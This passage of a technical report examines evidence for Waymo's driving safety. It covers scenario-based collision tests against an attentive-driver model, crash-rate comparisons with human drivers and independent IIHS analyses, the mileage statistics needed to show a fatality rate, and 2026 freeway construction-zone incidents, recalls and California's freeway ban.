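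A company's report of a fix also does not prove that the fault is repaired. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars could pass stopped school buses that had their red lights flashing or stop arms out. It reported that an update had reached every affected car by 17 November. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents it had identified came afterward. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles (Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Almost a year of driving had passed since the update, so the incident count alone does not show that it had no effect. However, the cars were still passing stopped school buses after Waymo had declared the repair complete.

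## Waymo's reconstructed crashes and its record on the road

Waymo publishes more than its competitors do, including the design of the collision tests its software must pass before a launch and the miles its cars drive with nobody at the wheel. Recall filings rarely include the miles driven. Both the tests and the driving record evaluate the whole driving system, not the forecaster alone. They don't cover V2X messages, because the cars forecast from their own sensors.

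### Conflicts that someone else starts

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes the tests. In each scenario, another road user does something surprising, such as running a red light, and the car must manoeuvre urgently to avoid a collision. The engineers listed combinations of road users, positions and manoeuvres, dropped those that could not lead to a conflict, and then checked the list against police crash databases and recordings of human crashes and near-crashes.

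Most of the scenarios begin on a closed track. Staff act out the conflict at a safe distance while a Waymo car's sensors record it. Engineers can then change the other vehicle's position or speed in the recording until a collision is imminent. They simulate the sensor data from scratch when a conflict is too dangerous or impractical to stage.

The software under test drives through each scenario in simulation and must detect the other road users from sensor data. Each part of the software runs with a delay set at the 95th percentile of its running time in the real car.

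The test for San Francisco and central Phoenix in 2022 had more than 13,000 scenarios. In 52% of them the conflict was with another vehicle, and in the rest with a pedestrian or cyclist. The engineers sorted the scenarios into 35 groups by type of conflict. They chose scenarios that an attentive human driver would sometimes fail, because very easy scenarios and unavoidable crashes do not separate good software from bad. The results cannot be converted into a crash rate because the scenarios are not weighted by how often they occur on the road.

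### An attentive driver as the yardstick

Waymo compares its software with a model of a driver who, unlike any real driver, is always sober and watching the conflict when it begins. Waymo calls the model NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict".

The model's response time increases linearly with how long the surprising event takes to unfold, with the line fitted to recordings of human drivers. For example, with an illustrative intercept of 0.4 s and slope of 0.5, the model responds after 0.9 s to an event that unfolds in one second and after 1.4 s to one that takes two. Waymo lowers the intercept for pedestrians and cyclists, which makes the benchmark stricter. The simulation then tries braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps the best result. This also makes the benchmark demanding, because a human driver would have to choose one of them immediately.

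To pass, the software must do at least as well as the model in every group, both in the number of collisions and in the number likely to cause serious injury. "Likely" means an estimated probability of at least 5% for a crash between two vehicles, or at least 1.5% when a vehicle hits a child on foot.

The 2022 software passed, but Kusano and colleagues do not publish collision counts for the groups, so outsiders cannot see by how much. They did check the simulator by repeating about 70 scenarios on a track with soft mannequins, and required the simulator to produce at least as many collisions as the track tests did.

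Waymo's engineers also tested whether the library was complete. They simulated 419 collisions, each following a moment when a test driver had taken over, and 106 did not match any scenario in the library. In 46 of those, a vehicle left a parking spot or driveway in a way the engineers had not foreseen. Zoox's 2025 crash also involved a car leaving a driveway. Waymo added the missing scenarios, but the library's failure to cover 25% of the collisions after years of testing suggests that rare behaviour will keep turning up.

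The tests leave out sensor failures. They also leave out crashes that the car's own evasive action might cause, such as a following driver hitting it after it stops.

### Fatal crashes replayed

Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers around Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of the drivers. Waymo reports that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. The first result is unsurprising, since software that obeys speed limits and cannot drive drunk would not start many of these conflicts.

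Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, compared Waymo's software with the attentive driver model in the 16 conflicts the software entered. The model avoided ten of the collisions (62.5%), made five less severe and failed to soften one. It reduced the total risk of serious injury by 84%, while the software reduced it by 93%, so less than half as much risk remained with the software. The software's risk was also lower than the model's in each individual case.

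Sixteen conflicts are too few to estimate a driver's success rate precisely. If a driver avoids 10 of 16, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 35% to 85%. The study first appeared in 2022, so the tested software is probably well behind the version now on the road.

### Crash rates over 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares the number of crashes they had with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, regardless of who was at fault. The table shows some of the results. The overall counts are calculated from the differences and percentages Waymo publishes. The intervals are calculated from the counts with the exact Poisson method, which treats crashes as independent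 events, and they ignore any uncertainty in the human figure.

| Crashes | Waymo | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Any injury, side contact between vehicles | 12 | 68 | 82% | 69–91% |
| Airbag deployed, side contact between vehicles | 3 | 23 | 87% | 62–97% |
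| Any injury, vehicles at intersections | 15 | 404 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Any injury, front of one vehicle into rear of another | 88 | 169 | 48% | 36–58% |

Waymo's "lateral" group, which covers side contact, is the closest to the lane-change crashes that side-collision warnings address. With 12 crashes observed, the true average could be anywhere from 6.2 to 21.0. That is 9% to 31% of the human figure of 68, a large improvement even at the upper end.

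The smallest reduction is in rear-end crashes, which include those where the Waymo car is in front and those where it is behind. In most of them, another driver probably hit the Waymo car from behind, as an independent study described below suggests.

### How fair the human benchmark is

The figures for human drivers come from police reports and traffic counts in the counties where Waymo operates. They cover passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, because crash rates are higher in dense districts. It does not adjust for time of day, although crashes are more frequent late at night.

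Drivers often don't report crashes to the police, so Waymo raises its benchmark for injury crashes by a factor of 1/0.68, or about 1.47, on the assumption that 32% go unreported. Without this correction, the expected number of injury crashes would fall from 1,024 to about 696, and the reduction would still be 74%, compared with 82%. Waymo does not correct the figures for serious injuries and airbags, which probably makes human drivers look slightly better than they are.

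The benchmark for Waymo's record on the road is the average across all drivers, including drunk, tired and distracted ones. Waymo cannot calculate a crash rate for the attentive driver in its simulations, because nobody records how many miles people drive attentively. A fleet could therefore crash less often than the average driver but more often than a sober, attentive one.

### Independent checks

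The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, did its own comparison of Waymo and human drivers for 2021 to 2024. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash narratives that companies must send to the regulator and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles. Smart Cities Dive reports rates of 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%. Accounting only for chance variation in the count of 64, the 95% interval for that reduction is roughly 60% to 76%.

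Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, and other drivers ran into theirs 40% less often. This fits the table above, where rear-end crashes fell least.

The results for individual cities vary much more. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, and a 4% increase in Austin, where there were few crashes. Waymo itself reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco.

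Part of that gap comes from geography. The IIHS benchmark covers the whole urban area, while Waymo weights its benchmark towards the busy streets its cars use. In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, Waymo's researchers cite an analysis in which the human crash rate was over 30% higher in the parts of San Francisco where the fleet drove than in the county as a whole. Raising the IIHS benchmark by 30% would increase the 35% reduction to about 50%. The rest may come from the different periods studied and from minor crashes, which IIHS counted and Waymo's injury figure omits.

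*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crash types across all companies that run automated driving systems (ADS), which does not require mileage. This cannot show whether robotaxis crash more or less often than people, but it reveals problems in the federal data. One is that companies tow a robotaxi that cannot restart itself even when the damage is small, so tows exaggerate the severity of its crashes. Among the more serious crashes, sideswipes between vehicles going the same way made up 2.2 times the human share when any tow counted as a sign of severity, but 0.34 times when only a tow of the other vehicle counted.

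Companies also write the narratives. Jang used a language model to classify crashes from the text and checked the results against the recorded points of contact. The model identified only seven of the 26 crashes in which the contact data showed the robotaxi as the striking vehicle. Teoh and colleagues read the narratives themselves, which may have helped, but they relied on the same company-written accounts.

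Empty cars distort the comparison in Waymo's favour because they have no passengers to injure. About half of the driverless crashes in Jang's data involved an empty robotaxi, which accounted for about 42% of the difference between robotaxis and human drivers in the share of crashes that injured someone. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that its reduction in airbag crashes is also 82%. This is a good reply for the overall result, but the airbag counts for side crashes are very small.

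### How many miles a death rate needs

Deaths are too rare for this kind of comparison. Suppose a fleet drives $n$ miles without a fatal crash. If its true rate were $\lambda$ per mile, the chance of such a clean record would be $e^{-\lambda n}$. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

$$e^{-\lambda n}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad\lambda=\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

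To show that a fleet is no worse than 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, a recent US rate, $n$ must be about 240 million miles. At the 2024 rate of 1.20, it is 250 million. Every fatal crash raises the requirement:

| Fatal crashes so far | Miles needed to show a rate no higher than 1.20 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 250 million |
| 1 | 395 million |
| 2 | 525 million |
| 3 | 646 million |

Waymo has driven more than the first of these distances, but its category of serious injury or worse combines serious injuries with deaths, and the company says it has driven too few miles to test fatal crashes separately. The national rate is also a poor comparison for city streets because it includes rural roads and freeways. It measures deaths per mile, while a comparison of fleets would use the number of vehicles involved in fatal crashes.

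A fleet with half the human death rate could still easily fail the test, because it would average 1.5 fatal crashes in 250 million miles and have only a 22% chance of none. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculated 30 billion miles for a far stricter target.

### One record for many parts and many releases

A low crash rate is weak evidence that a forecaster is accurate, because other parts of the system can compensate for its errors. Suppose forecaster A misses 1 in 100 cut-ins, but its planner keeps such long gaps that only 1 in 1,000 misses leads to a crash. Forecaster B misses 1 in 1,000 cut-ins, and with its planner, 1 in 100 misses leads to a crash. Both cars crash once in 100,000 cut-ins. A car with forecaster A and forecaster B's planner would crash once in 10,000.

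Waymo's 12 side crashes could likewise reflect good forecasts of neighbouring cars, cautious rules for lane changes, or other drivers making room. Jang found that in same-direction sideswipes the robotaxi was standing still in 65% of cases, compared with 6% for human-driven vehicles. Accurately forecasting the other car's movement does little to help a stationary car avoid a sideswipe. To measure the forecaster's effect, engineers would have to replace it and keep everything else the same, which they can do in closed-loop simulation but hardly on the road.

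The record also pools every software release since the service began. Waymo defends this because splitting the data would make the results less certain, and researchers also pool results for automatic emergency braking systems from different carmakers. But passengers ride with the current release, and driving by earlier releases is only partial evidence of its safety. Although most of its code has been on the road before, a changed forecaster or planner may fail in new ways.

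The fleet covered about 50 million miles between April and June 2026, based on Quartz (2026), which put the total at over 220 million in March. At that pace, a release in use for five weeks would cover about 20 million miles and, at the pooled rate, have 13 or 14 injury crashes. If the new release doubled that rate, an alarm set at 21 crashes would detect the change about nine times in ten. The expected number of side crashes with injuries is only 0.9. An alarm set at four of these crashes, which keeps false alarms below 5%, would detect a doubling about one time in ten.

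Simulation is needed to measure what these counts cannot. Waymo can run every release through the same scenarios and compare the results, but the comparison needs interpretation. Kusano and colleagues describe a release that had more simulated collisions than the previous one in one group of scenarios with pedestrians crossing. The older software had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian, while the newer one braked earlier and harder. They judged the new behaviour more cautious and approved it because the group still met the pass mark.

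### Closed freeway lanes

Neither the 2022 tests nor the crash comparison covers freeways, where many of Waymo's problems in 2026 occurred. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), one Waymo car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had changed its operations. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes with active construction, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

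On 8 June, Waymo decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more priority over other hazards and slows the car when it may be inside one. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, and every driverless car had the update by 29 June.

The thirteen entries on three days are also a reason for caution about the Poisson intervals, which assume that events are independent. Cars with the same software can fail together at the same closure, as two Waymo cars did with the towed pickup. Where one fault can cause several crashes, the true uncertainty is larger than the intervals indicate.

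On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) amended Waymo's permit to ban its driverless cars from the state's freeways, Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The DMV cited "recurring incursions by [Waymo's] vehicles into active construction zones" despite earlier corrective action, in a statement quoted in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Three cars had entered a closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Highway 280 in San Francisco.

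Waymo said the Highway 101 entries caused no collisions or injuries. It paused freeway driving in all five areas where it was available. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists these as the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

Waymo issued two more recalls on 19 November. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and the other concerns intersections where a person directs traffic (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). Waymo was still developing the remedy for closed lanes, according to The Machine Record, whose entry relies on press reports.

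A crash count would have missed these events even if it had included freeways, because the reported entries into closed lanes ended without a collision. The scenario tests are also a poor fit because they begin with another road user's surprising move, while a coned-off lane is a fixed hazard that the car itself drives into. The patrol cars are closer to a forecasting problem. Police slow traffic by driving across several lanes at low speed, and a forecaster trained on ordinary traffic might treat the patrol cars as slow cars with free space beside them. Waymo has not published what its software forecast.
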